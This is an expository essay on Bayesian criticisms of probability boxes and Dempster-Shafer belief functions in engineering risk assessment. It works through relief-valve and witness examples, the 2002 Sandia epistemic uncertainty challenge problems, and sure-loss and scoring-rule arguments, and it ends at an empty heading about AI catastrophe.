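# Bayesian objections to probability boxes and belief functions in risk assessment

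## What probability boxes and belief functions are, and what Bayesians object to

Probability boxes (p-boxes) and belief functions give a lower and an upper bound on how likely an event is, rather than a single probability, when the evidence seems too thin to support one. Engineers use them in risk assessment to estimate how likely a system is to fail and with what consequences, mainly where data are scarce, badly measured or in conflict. Bayesians instead express every uncertainty, whatever its origin, as a single probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Bayesians have criticised belief functions almost since they appeared, and much of the criticism also applies to p-boxes.

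The dispute rests on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. In *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, Dubois illustrates the first with the daily rainfall in Siena, which varies from day to day, and the second with the birth date of Brazil's president, which is fixed, though most people could give only a rough range for it. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) point out in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, at least in principle, but can only improve the description of aleatory uncertainty. Hardly anyone doubts that probability suits aleatory uncertainty such as the rainfall, but people disagree about whether it also suits epistemic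 uncertainty such as the birth date.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a chemical plant fits a relief valve of a new design, and the owner wants to know the chance that it will fail within two years. The design has no service history, but the owner has some engineers' opinions and the records of ten older valves of a similar type.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, the probability distribution she holds before considering the evidence at hand, and updates it on that evidence. Suppose she ends with an exponential distribution (the standard model for failures that occur at a constant rate) with a mean life of 20 years. The chance of failure within two years is then $1-e^{-2/20}$, or 9.5%. The owner can use this precise probability directly in a decision. He gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of these utilities,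 each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and the Bayesian rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. If replacing the valve in advance loses 1 unit of utility and removes the risk, while a failure loses 20, then leaving the valve alone loses 1.9 units on average, so the owner should replace it.

Now suppose the engineers accept the exponential shape but will say only that the mean life is between 10 and 40 years. The cumulative distribution $F(x)$ of a quantity gives the probability that the quantity is no larger than $x$. A p-box is a pair of such curves, $\underline{F}$ and $\overline{F}$, with the unknown true curve between them. Here the two curves are the exponentials with means of 40 and 10 years, and their values at two years are 4.9% and 18.1%. The box also includes every other rising curve that fits between these two, exponential or not, so an analyst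 who keeps only the box loses what the engineers agreed about the shape.

The records of the ten older valves give a third kind of answer. Inspectors opened these valves only occasionally, so they know each failure time only as a range: one valve failed between installation and year 2, two failed between years 1 and 6, and seven were still working at year 5. The engineers assume that no such valve lasts beyond 60 years. An analyst can record this information as a mass function, which assigns weights to sets of possibilities. Here the weights are 0.1 on the interval from 0 to 2 years, 0.2 on the interval from 1 to 6, and 0.7 on the interval from 5 to 60. The chance of failure within two years is at least 10%, because only the first interval lies wholly within that period, and at most 30%, because only the first and second intervals overlap it.

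The three answers differ in form: a single number, a pair of curves, and a set of weights on ranges. Their widths do not show which method is more cautious, because the answers are based on different inputs.

### Lower and upper probabilities

All the bounds above are instances of one idea. Let a credal set be the set of probability distributions that an assessor has not ruled out. (Many writers also require the set to be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members.) The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

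$$\underline{P}(A)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}P(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}P(A)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not }A).$$

Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, define a p-box as the credal set of all distributions whose cumulative curves stay between the two edges. They give the example of someone who is not sure that a coin is fair and puts the chance of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. No single probability can express that doubt, since 1/2 would also describe a coin that a laboratory had tested ten thousand times and found fair.

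The classic argument for using a single number comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1935 defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket worth 1 euro if the event occurs. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and your prices for them are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. Someone can sell you all three tickets for 1.20 euros, and you will collect only 1 euro whatever happens. If your prices add up to less than 1, they can buy all three from you and you also lose. You avoid a certain loss only if your prices sum to exactly 1, which makes them a probability distribution.

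Dubois explains that the statistician Peter Walley dropped the requirement that people be willing to sell at the same price at which they would buy. In his version, the lower probability of an event is the highest price you would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell it. The gap between them can be any size, but Walley still rules out prices that guarantee a loss. The betting argument for a single number therefore depends on requiring two-sided prices, and much of the theoretical disagreement is about whether that requirement is reasonable.

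### Masses, belief and plausibility

Belief functions start from the masses. The masses $m(B)$ sum to one, and the empty set gets none. For any event $A$, two sums follow:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B),\qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=1-\mathrm{Bel}(\text{not }A).$$

The belief in an event $A$ is the total mass on sets that imply $A$. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with $A$, meaning those that do not imply "not $A$".

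*Theory of belief functions*, by Denœux, gives an example with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary, and a witness whose testimony points to Peter or John. The witness is drunk 20% of the time, so a mass of 0.8 goes to the set {Peter, John}. The other 0.2 goes to the set of all three suspects rather than to Mary alone, because testimony from a drunk witness is no evidence about any of them.

| The culprit is | Belief | Plausibility |
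|---|---|---|
| Peter | 0 | 1 |
| John | 0 | 1 |
| Mary | 0 | 0.2 |
| Peter or John | 0.8 | 1 |
| Peter or Mary | 0 | 1 |
| John or Mary | 0 | 1 |

In Mary's row, the belief is 0 because no subset of {Mary} has any mass. The plausibility is 0.2, which is 1 minus the belief in "Peter or John". The beliefs in "Mary" and "not Mary" add up to 0.8, and the missing 0.2 measures ignorance. For Peter alone, the bounds run from 0 to 1, which is vacuous because it rules nothing out.

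A precise distribution would have to divide the masses among the three people. If the analyst splits each mass equally among the names in its set, Peter and John each get about 0.47 and Mary gets about 0.07. The testimony gives no reason to prefer this split to one that assigns the whole 0.8 to Peter. If every mass is on a single possibility, belief and plausibility coincide, and the result is an ordinary probability distribution.

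### From masses to a p-box and back

When the masses are assigned to intervals of numbers, they determine a p-box, which Ferson and colleagues construct as follows. The upper curve at a given value is the total mass of all intervals that begin at or before it, which is the plausibility that the quantity is no larger than that value. The lower curve is the total mass of only those intervals that end at or before it, which is the belief. For the ten valves, the upper curve starts at 0.1 and jumps to 0.3 at year 1 and to 1 at year 5, while the lower curve reaches those values at years 2, 6 and 60. At year 2, the upper curve is at 0.3 and the lower curve is at 0.1, as before.

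To convert a p-box into a belief function, an analyst draws a horizontal line from each corner of one edge across to the other edge, cutting the box into rectangles. The horizontal extent of each rectangle is an interval, and its height is the mass on that interval. A box with smooth edges, like the exponential one, has no corners, so Ferson and colleagues approximate it with 100 slices of equal height.

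Converting a belief function to a p-box and back loses information. For example, one belief function might put half its mass on the interval from 1 to 3 and half on the interval from 2 to 4, while another puts half on 1 to 4 and half on 2 to 3. Both give the same p-box, because their intervals have the same lower and upper ends. But the belief that the quantity lies between 2 and 3 is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Ferson and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that the two formats are essentially equivalent for risk analysis, and leave the proof to later work.

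### When the bounds enclose a probability

Belief and plausibility can always be read mathematically as the lower and upper limits of some true probability. The *Historical appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on imprecise probabilities notes that every belief function gives the lower bounds of some set of probability distributions. But whether that set corresponds to anything real depends on where the masses came from.

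Sometimes it plainly does. Dubois describes an opinion poll in which people may name a candidate, or say only "left wing", or "one of these two moderates", or give no opinion at all. The mass on a set of candidates is the share of people who gave that answer. Each voter has one preferred candidate, so the share who favour a given candidate is a definite number, and belief and plausibility bound it. The ten old valves are the same sort of case. Each failed at one definite time, and the share that failed within two years is somewhere between 10% and 30%. (Whether the new valve will behave like the old ones is a further question, which the masses do not touch.)

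In the witness example, by contrast, the 0.8 is the chance that the testimony is reliable, and nobody supposes that a random process picked the culprit. The American statistician Glenn Shafer built his theory on cases like this one. In *Constructive Probability* (1981), he asks the reader to imagine that someone draws a code at random from a list, encodes a message with it and sends the result. The receiver knows the list and the chance of each code, but not which code was drawn. He decodes the message with every code in turn, and each time gets a statement of the form "the truth is in the set $A$". The mass of $A$ is the total chance of the codes that produce $A$, and $\mathrm{Bel}(A)$ is the chance that the true message implies $A$. In Shafer's account, we assess evidence by finding the coded message it most resembles. All the randomness lies in the evidence, so there is no underlying chance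 of guilt for the two numbers to bound.

Shafer distinguishes belief functions sharply from lower probabilities, even when the numbers are identical. A person who states lower probabilities compares the evidence to knowing that chance generated the truth, according to some law in a given set. The two theories also use different rules to revise their numbers when new evidence arrives. Even supporters of belief functions have never quite settled the distinction. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Shafer was still disappointed that researchers keen to develop the theory interpreted it in widely different ways. Anyone reading a belief function in a risk assessment therefore first needs to know whether its masses are counts of vague observations or degrees of trust in a source.

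### Origins and present use

The masses go back to the Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster. In the 1950s R. A. Fisher was still defending a method for getting probabilities for an unknown parameter from a statistical model and data, without a prior. The method needed continuous data. Dempster worked on extending it to data such as counts, and in a series of articles in the late 1960s he arrived at upper and lower probabilities. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls studying these articles in the summer of 1971 and seeing in them a calculus for evidence of any kind, statistical or not. He renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and in 1976 published *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. The book's central tool is Dempster's rule, which combines independent bodies of evidence. Engineers and artificial intelligence researchers took the book up. Shafer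 attributes this to its accessible mathematics, its simple way of expressing ignorance (zero belief on both sides of a question) and the amount of work it left for others to do.

P-boxes have a separate origin. In 1990, Robert Williamson and Tom Downs published bounds on cumulative distributions, with algorithms for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing quantities known only through such bounds. Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* followed in 1991 and gave the general theory its fullest form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits that book with much of the popularity of the term "imprecise probability", which covers methods that use bounds or sets of distributions. In the 2003 Sandia report, Ferson and colleagues brought p-boxes and belief functions together for working risk analysts, recommending both for problems with small samples, poor measurements,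 partly specified distributions, and unknown dependence between inputs.

A floor beam example in Beer, Ferson and Kreinovich (2012), *Imprecise Probabilities in Engineering Analyses*, shows what engineers hoped to gain. The beam must not sag beyond a strict limit, and the designer knows the load only as a range. If she assumes a uniform distribution over the range, she gets an average deflection, which would change if she chose another distribution. If she carries the range itself through the calculation, she directly gets the greatest possible deflection, which is the quantity the limit restricts. Beer and colleagues still call Bayesian methods very powerful where an expert holds a real opinion and some data exist to correct it.

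P-boxes and belief functions remain uncommon in everyday risk management. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) screened about 370 candidate publications and sorted the methods they found into five families: probabilistic methods, evidence theory together with fuzzy logic, structured expert judgement, graphical tools such as risk matrices, and hybrids. Probabilistic methods still predominate. Belief functions belong to the second family. According to the review, methods in this family rely heavily on expert judgement for their inputs and have no common standard for calibration, which has limited their use in regulated fields where standard numerical outputs are expected. The review mentions p-boxes, and imprecise probability in general, as complementary frameworks, but leaves them out of the classification because it concentrates on methods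 in common operational use. This exclusion suggests that p-boxes are not widely used in practice, although a review of publications is only indirect evidence of what risk departments do.

### The Bayesian objections

The oldest objection is that bounds come without a coherent theory of decision. Bayesians hold that the purpose of a probability is to guide choice through expected utility. With the engineers' p-box in place of the single number, the average cost of leaving the valve alone ranges from just under 1 unit to 3.6, while replacing it costs exactly 1. The owner should leave the valve in place at the low end of the range and replace it at the high end, so the bounds alone do not settle what he should do. He needs an additional rule, and Bayesians argue that any rule that departs from expected utility will in some cases lead him to choices that he cannot defend together. The statistician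 John Pratt told Shafer in 1986 that procedures which conflict with expected utility are "incoherent, 'irrational,' or whatever you want to call it". Belief functions seem especially open to this objection. Shafer reports that early reviewers, most of them unhappy with Bayesian theory themselves, asked what a degree of belief meant if nobody could bet on it. His 1976 book dealt only with judging evidence, and his own proposal for making decisions, finished in 1982, was not published until 2016.

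Critics also object that wide bounds do not always mean that little is known about the hazard, though readers of a risk report will take them that way. An interval can widen because a formula contains the same quantity twice, because the analyst did not say how two inputs depend on each other, or because of an observation whose every possible result widens the bounds (statisticians call this dilation). Converting evidence into a p-box can also widen the bounds. In an example from Ferson and colleagues, the evidence shows that a quantity between 0 and 1 lies either below 0.1 or above 0.9. As a p-box, this evidence is indistinguishable from knowing only that the quantity lies between 0 and 1. The upper probability of a value in the middle rises from 0 to 1 although nobody has learned anything new, so a regulator who acts on that figure is responding to the analyst's choice of format.

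Finally, Bayesians say that these methods postpone the choice of a prior rather than avoid it. Somebody chose 10 and 40 years as the limits for the valve's mean life. With 8 and 60, the chance of failure within two years would run from 3.3% to 22.1%, and the engineers have no better grounds for one pair of limits than a Bayesian has for her prior. Advocates of bounds partly concede the point. Beer and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an interval still requires exact numbers, for its limits instead of for the quantity itself, and Shafer remarks that lower probabilities don't escape the Bayesian emphasis on priors as thoroughly as one might think. One recognised way to build a p-box is robust Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst repeats a Bayesian calculation over a set of priors and draws the box around all the updated distributions, but she still has to choose the set. The critics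 add that when the owner decides about his valve, he will act as though the chance of failure were a particular figure between the limits, and so will choose a probability later than the Bayesian does and without having to defend it.

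## The Sandia challenge problems and the choice of a prior

On 6 and 7 August 2002, Sandia National Laboratories held a workshop on epistemic uncertainty in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Its organisers had found little agreement among risk analysts, modellers and information theorists even on how to represent uncertainty about a single quantity, so they invited everyone to solve the same small set of numerical problems. The simplest problem is small enough to solve both with and without a prior, so it is a good test of the objection that bounds only postpone the choice of a prior.

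### The workshop and its simplest problem

In *Challenge problems*, Oberkampf, Helton and colleagues (2004) give participants two systems to analyse: the equation $Y=(a+b)^a$ and a weight on a damped spring driven by an oscillating force. The equation comes in six versions. The first gives one range for $a$ and one for $b$. Later versions give several ranges from different sources, some of which contradict each other, and still later ones give a probability distribution for $b$. Oberkampf and colleagues discouraged participants from adding assumptions and asked them to declare any they made. One such assumption was that a quantity with a known range is a random variable within that range, which is where a Bayesian would begin.

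In *Summary from the epistemic uncertainty workshop*, Ferson, Joslyn and colleagues review the results and say that the organisers did not know whether people with radically different views of probability would give the same answers. If they did, their disagreement would be purely philosophical, but if their answers led to different decisions, analysts would have to settle which approach to use.

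In the first version, $a$ lies between 0.1 and 1 and $b$ lies between 0 and 1. For any given $a$, $Y$ grows with $b$, so the smallest values occur at $b=0$, where $Y=a^a$. This falls from 0.79 at $a=0.1$ to 0.692 at $a=1/e$ (about 0.37) and then climbs to 1. The largest value of $Y$ is 2, at $a=b=1$. Almost all the papers that attempted this version gave the interval from 0.692 to 2, whether they used belief functions, p-boxes or Walley's lower probabilities. Two papers gave 0.79 as the lower limit because their authors checked only the endpoints of the two ranges and missed the minimum at $a=1/e$.

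The agreement is less impressive than it looks because all these methods reduce to the same interval arithmetic when the inputs are plain ranges. Ferson and colleagues also admit that the people who chose to attend may have guaranteed a consensus, and that this consensus included few probabilists.

### What a prior adds

The organisers asked only what solvers could conclude about $Y$, and kept decisions out of the exercise. But suppose $Y$ measures the stress on a part that fails above 1.5, and a safety rule requires a redesign if the probability of failure exceeds 5%. The two ranges give only vacuous bounds on that probability, 0 and 1. This is because the part certainly fails if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but if $a$ is 0.1, $Y$ cannot exceed about 1.01 whatever $b$ is. The ranges do, however, rule out any value of $Y$ above 2.

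A Bayesian would put a prior on each quantity. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior on $b$. For a given $a$, the part fails when $b$ exceeds $1.5^{1/a}-a$, so the chance of failure is $1+a-1.5^{1/a}$ when that figure is positive. It is positive only when $a$ is above 0.735, and it reaches 0.5 at $a=1$. If $f(a)$ is the prior density of $a$, and $a$ and $b$ are independent, then

$$P(Y>1.5)=\int_{0.735}^{1}\left(1+a-1.5^{1/a}\right)f(a)\,da.$$

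A uniform prior on $a$ gives 7.8%, so the rule requires a redesign. Another analyst might be unsure of the order of magnitude of $a$ and choose a log-uniform prior, which makes a value between 0.1 and 0.2 as likely as one between 0.4 and 0.8. She gets 3.4%, so she keeps the design. A third analyst might be used to working with $1/a$, just as some people use mean lifetimes instead of failure rates. If he chooses a uniform prior on $1/a$, which runs from 1 to 10, he gets 1.0%.

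| Prior on $a$ (with $b$ uniform) | Chance that $a$ exceeds 0.735 | Chance that $Y$ exceeds 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in $a$ | 29% | 7.8% |
| Uniform in $\log a$ | 13% | 3.4% |
| Uniform in $1/a$ | 4% | 1.0% |
| None, only the range | 0 to 100% | 0 to 50% |

Most of the spread comes from differences in the middle column. Failure requires a high value of $a$, and the three priors assign different probabilities to high values. The three analysts have the same evidence, yet only one orders a redesign.

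### Can anyone know only a range?

The statistician Anthony O'Hagan of the University of Sheffield objected to the exercise before it took place. He wrote on the project's website that he did not believe anyone could know only that a parameter lies in an interval, and he called such problems "non-problems". After the workshop, O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argued that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty, and that the challenge problems do not resemble what an analyst can realistically learn from experts.

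The second of these claims is quite persuasive here. An engineer who gives a range of 0.1 to 1 for $a$ can usually also say whether 0.9 would surprise her more than 0.3. Suppose she puts the chance that $a$ exceeds 0.735 at 20%. With $b$ still uniform, this one answer cuts the upper limit on the chance of failure from 50% to 10%, because even at $a=1$ the part fails only half the time. It also rules out all three priors in the table, which put the chance that $a$ exceeds 0.735 at 29%, 13% and 4%.

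O'Hagan and Oakley attempted some of the problems, using a Bayesian method that treats the imprecision of an expert's statements as one more uncertainty to quantify. But they had to add information that the problems did not contain, so the organisers could not compare their answer with the others. Roger Cooke, of the Technical University of Delft, refused to try. He called the problems "bizarre" and said that experts' subjective probabilities would be enough for any real problem. Other participants complained that the organisers had given analysts no access to the engineers whose knowledge they were supposed to draw out.

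Ferson and colleagues replied with situations in which the evidence is itself a range. An inspector finds a component working on one visit and broken on the next, as with the old relief valves, so it failed at some time between the two. A digital display reads 12.64, so the value is between 12.635 and 12.645, with no reason to think the middle more likely. A laboratory reports only that the concentration of a chemical is below the smallest amount its test can detect. Sometimes nobody has studied a quantity, and physical limits are the only information about it.

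These examples show that a single observation can yield only a range, but O'Hagan's claim was about everything a person knows. A chemist whose test finds nothing has usually tested other sites and has some idea of the concentrations to expect. O'Hagan (2014) later went further and argued that the result of a measurement should be a probability distribution, with expert judgement accounting for the sources of error that data cannot settle. Ferson and colleagues concede that one could dispute whether the limits on a reading are absolute. But they also want to allow an analysis that excludes personal belief and uses only what measurement, experiment and theory have established. They describe engineers who say "I don't know", and analysts who insist that the engineers know more than they admit.

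O'Hagan is probably right that a conversation with an expert nearly always produces more than a range, but it doesn't necessarily produce a single distribution. After the engineer says "one in five", the chance of failure could still be anywhere between 0 and 10%. To justify insisting on one number, a Bayesian needs the stronger claim that only a single probability is logical. Two older arguments support that claim, one about bets and one about scoring forecasts.

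### The argument from sure loss

As the three 1-euro tickets showed, an opponent can force a sure loss on anyone who will both buy and sell at prices that break the rules of probability. If your prices follow the rules, every trade has an average value of zero under your own probabilities, so no set of trades can lose in every outcome.

De Finetti's argument does not determine which probability to hold. All three priors in the table avoid a sure loss, and so does a prior that puts all its weight on $a=1$. Bayesians know this, and many hold that a probability has to meet further standards. In his lecture *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, Dawid (2018) stresses that for de Finetti "subjective" did not mean "anything goes", and that a person's probabilities should take full account of what she knows. That is sound advice, but a person can ignore it without facing a sure loss, and it does not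 help an analyst who knows too little to choose among the three priors.

Walley replied by letting buying and selling prices differ. In *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, Dubois and Guyonnet (2011) give the condition that prevents a loss in every outcome, which is that at least one probability distribution must place each ticket's average value between its buying and selling prices. A person who keeps to her prices then never pays more for a ticket than its average value under that distribution, and never sells one for less, so the average result of any set of trades is zero or better. A set of trades that lost in every outcome would have a negative average, so her prices rule it out.

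Walley also required the prices to be coherent, meaning that each top price must be at least as high as the others imply. If a bettor would pay 0.3 for each of two tickets on events that cannot both happen, she should be ready to pay 0.6 for the combined ticket. A top price of 0.5 would not expose her to a sure loss, but it would be lower than the price she has already committed to by pricing the separate tickets.

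An analyst who regards the three priors as the limits of reasonable opinion could therefore buy a ticket on failure at up to 0.010, sell one at 0.078 or more, and decline to trade in between. No opponent could make her lose for certain. The same is true of an analyst who has only the two ranges and so will pay nothing for the ticket and sell it only for 1, but his prices give no information about the part. Avoiding sure loss is a weak test, because Bayesians can't use it to choose a prior and Walley's followers can't use it to decide how wide their bounds should be.

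Defenders of the two-sided price answer that nobody can avoid betting, because the designer must either change the part or leave it alone. This is true, but an observer learns less about her probability from a forced choice than from a price. If she orders the redesign, the observer can infer at most that she acted as though the chance of failure were above 5%. A long series of choices with different thresholds would narrow the range, but only if she made all of them as if from one fixed probability, which is the point in dispute.

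### The argument from scoring

In *Scoring Rules and the Inevitability of Probability* (1982), the British statistician Dennis Lindley sought an argument that did not depend on anyone's willingness to gamble. He supposed that a person states a number for each uncertain event and later receives a penalty that depends on the number and on what happened. The best-known penalty, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A person who believes that the chance of an event is $p$ minimizes her expected Brier penalty only by reporting $p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

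The case of the drunk witness shows how the argument works against degrees of belief. The testimony gave a belief of 0 in "Mary did it" and 0.8 in "Mary did not". If an analyst submits these as forecasts, the total penalty is $1^2+0.8^2=1.64$ if Mary is guilty and $0^2+0.2^2=0.04$ if she is innocent. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, which sum to 1, do better in both cases, with penalties of 1.62 and 0.02. Lindley showed that a similar result holds for a wide class of penalties, provided that the penalties for different events are summed. Some alternative will do better in every outcome unless the analyst's numbers are probabilities or can be converted into probabilities by a fixed rule.

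Shafer's book dealt with judging evidence, and he did not offer his degrees of belief as forecasts. The result is still an objection to treating a single column of beliefs in a risk report as forecasts. It doesn't apply to an analyst who reports both numbers for Mary, 0 and 0.2, because Lindley's rules allow only one number per event. To extend the result to that analyst, someone would have to design a penalty for intervals.

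Interval forecasts are hard to score. One could judge an interval by whichever end is nearer the truth, but then an interval from 0 to 1 is never penalized, and everybody will report it. One could add a penalty for width, but if it is heavy, people will report a single number whatever they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no real-valued penalty is strictly proper for interval forecasts.

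A rough argument shows why. Any report about an event carries one penalty if the event occurs and another if it doesn't, so it can be plotted as a point. A report can be strictly the best one for somebody only if no other report does at least as well in both cases. Such reports lie along a falling curve, since a lower penalty in one case means a higher penalty in the other. Single probabilities fit along such a curve in order, from 0 to 1. Intervals take two numbers to describe, so they cannot all be laid along a curve without jumps or overlaps. If the penalties change smoothly with the report, some honest intervals must tie with other reports or lose to them.

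Seidenfeld and his colleagues proposed avoiding the obstacle with a score whose parts are compared in order, so that a later part matters only when the earlier ones tie. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), the philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler instead kept a single number for accuracy and weakened the requirement that a person expect her own opinions to be strictly more accurate than any alternative. They required only that she not expect an alternative to be more accurate, so she may expect a tie. They also characterised the measures of accuracy that meet this condition.

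Their reply seems logically adequate. Nobody has shown that a person with an interval is irrational, only that a certain kind of score cannot reward her for reporting it exactly. But intervals have a practical drawback. When analysts give single probabilities, a regulator with years of records can check whether about 5% of the parts given a 5% chance of failure did fail, and can grade the analysts with the Brier score, which rewards honesty. With intervals, the regulator can check whether the observed rate fell inside the bounds, but an analyst who always reports 0 to 1 will pass every time. The Bayesian loses this advantage for a hazard that has never occurred, because there are no records to check.

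### Do bounds only postpone the prior?

Much of the evidence from Albuquerque supports the charge. The ends of a range are also judgements, and Vicki Bier, of the University of Wisconsin at Madison, argued at the workshop that they may not be hard limits. In the simplest problem, an engineer who lowered the top of the range for $a$ from 1 to 0.7 would cut the upper probability of failure from 1 to 0, because $Y$ could then be no more than 1.45. An analyst whose prior put only a little probability above 0.7 would see a much smaller change, so someone who distrusts priors should distrust that endpoint at least as much.

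The versions with several sources require the analyst to make still more choices. In the third version, three sources give ranges for $a$ that do not overlap (0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 1), and four sources give ranges for $b$ that are just as inconsistent. Ferson and colleagues list the bounds that three groups put on the average value of $Y$. Scott Ferson and Janos Hajagos gave every source equal weight and got 0.95 to 1.25. Gert de Cooman and Matthias Troffaes looked for values that all the sources allowed, found none, and used the whole span of the ranges instead, which gave 0.69 to 2. Igor Kozine and Lev Utkin assigned the sources different degrees of credibility, which the problem statement had not supplied, and got 1.19 to 1.24. The groups had the same evidence, but the widths of their results ranged from 0.05 to 1.31 because they treated the conflicting sources differently.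 They had no more evidence for those choices than the three analysts had for their priors.

Some of the disagreement had other causes. In the fourth version, each input has only one source, and the logarithm of $b$ has a normal distribution with a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. The highest possible average of $Y$ occurs at $a=1$, where $Y=1+b$, and equals $1+e^{1+0.5^2/2}$, or 4.08. De Cooman and Troffaes reported this figure, but the other upper limits were 1.11, 3.7 and 4.42. The first two are too low for the problem as stated, perhaps because the analysts cut off the tail of the distribution or approximated it coarsely, two of the explanations that Ferson and colleagues consider. The third, from Ferson and Hajagos, is probably too high because their p-box also includes distributions of other shapes, the most extreme of which gives an average of 4.39.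 So ordinary calculation errors can make bounds wrong, and the p-box format can widen them, even when no one has tacitly assumed a prior.

Bounds from Bayesian methods depend explicitly on priors. In *The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities*, Zhang and Shields (2017) studied the buckling of a plate when only a few measurements of its material were available. They used several candidate distributions instead of one, so their results were a range of probabilities. When they took priors from earlier studies that seemed relevant but were subtly wrong for this material, the bounds could miss the true probabilities altogether, and some of the bias remained even with large data sets.

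Another, simpler basis for the charge is that the designer, like the owner of the relief valve, needs more than an interval to reach a decision. Yakov Ben-Haim, who has his own non-probabilistic theory of decisions under severe uncertainty, declined on principle to answer the challenge problems because he thinks a model of uncertainty makes sense only in the context of a decision. Bayesians would agree with him about that, though not about his theory.

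The table of priors supports the other side. An analyst who reports only 7.8% hides the fact that one equally defensible prior gives less than half that figure and another gives about an eighth of it. A Bayesian may answer that flat priors are a lazy default and that proper questioning of an expert would replace them. O'Hagan has since recommended recognised protocols such as SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, to reduce experts' biases in judging probabilities. But questioning an expert produces only a few numbers, and Jeremy Oakley and O'Hagan conceded in *Uncertainty in Prior Elicitations* (2007) that many distributions would fit an expert's statements equally well.

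The gap can be very large in the tails, where risk analysts most need an answer. Suppose an expert judges that the peak load on a beam is as likely to be above 100 units as below, and has an even chance of lying between 93 and 107. A normal curve with these properties gives a 0.006% chance of a load above 140. A Cauchy curve, which has the same general shape but much heavier tails, gives 5.5%, nearly a thousand times higher. More questions would probably rule out the Cauchy curve, but they would have to be about very rare loads, and experts find those questions the hardest to answer.

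Oakley and O'Hagan proposed a Bayesian remedy in which the person who questions the expert treats the expert's true distribution as unknown and holds a probability distribution over the candidates. Like a credal set, this produces a range of answers, but each answer has a weight, so the analyst can always average them into a single probability. Equal weights on the three priors in the table give a 4.0% chance of failure, so the design is accepted. More weight on the uniform prior could push the figure above 5%. The weights are themselves a prior over priors, and the problem provides no more basis for choosing them than for choosing the original prior.

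Bounds do postpone the choice of a prior, but sometimes that choice turns out to be unnecessary. If the safety rule required a redesign only above 10%, the design could stand under all three priors. With a threshold of 5%, the decision depends on the prior, and the calculation shows where to look for evidence, since the result depends almost entirely on whether $a$ exceeds 0.735. An analyst who reported one number would not have shown the designer either of these things, although a Bayesian who repeated her calculation over several priors, as in robust Bayesian analysis, would have. The range alone doesn't help, because bounds of 0 and 1 can't settle the decision at any threshold, and the analysts had to judge which priors were reasonable to get a useful result.

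### Middle positions among risk analysts

In the years after the workshop, several risk analysts looked for a position between O'Hagan's and Ferson's. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues discuss the thesis that "probability is perfect", which they attribute to Lindley and to O'Hagan and Oakley, among others. On this view, any imprecision comes from how analysts measure probabilities, and the remedy is to measure them better. Flage and colleagues accept that this may be right when the risk assessor also makes the decision. But in practice, the assessor usually reports to someone else, such as a minister deciding on safety measures, who has no particular reason to adopt the assessor's beliefs.

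In that situation, a probability does not show what it is based on. An assessor can arrive at the same figure from reliable models and abundant data, or from strong assumptions and almost no data. Flage and colleagues therefore want assessors to report both the measure of uncertainty and the background knowledge behind it, which would help a Bayesian report as much as an interval one. They also grant that experts may find it no easier to agree on a lower and an upper probability than on a single figure. They think intervals help most when experts agree on part of a problem. If the experts in Albuquerque had all accepted a uniform distribution for $b$ but disagreed about $a$, they could still have agreed that the chance of failure was between 0 and 50%. Flage and colleagues warn that such an interval can be very wide.

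In *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment for practical decision making*, Aven and Zio (2010) put more weight on the people who have to live with a decision. When knowledge is poor, many of them may not accept an assessment that consists of a few analysts' personal probabilities. Aven and Zio describe a broader alternative that lays out the uncertainties "plain and flat", without assumptions that nobody can prove right or wrong. The results from Albuquerque suggest that analysts can only approach this ideal, since someone still has to choose the endpoints and decide how to combine the sources. Flage and colleagues, including Aven and Zio, say that intervals will also need some assumptions in most cases, and suggest that decision makers will usually do best with both kinds of report.

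Dubois and Guyonnet acknowledge that they postpone a subjective choice, and they defend doing so. They object that a single prior on $a$ erases the difference between a quantity that varies and one that nobody has measured, since the calculation represents both as distributions and mixes them in the result. They would carry the range through the calculation and reduce the resulting bounds to a single figure only when no more evidence can be had, using a weight that reflects how cautious the decision maker is. A Bayesian will reply that this weight serves the same purpose as a prior. But the decision maker sets the weight after seeing how far apart the bounds are, whereas the Bayesian analyst chooses her prior on $a$ at the beginning, when the designer may not know that there is a choice to make.

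## Combining expert opinions on AI catastrophe with belief functions

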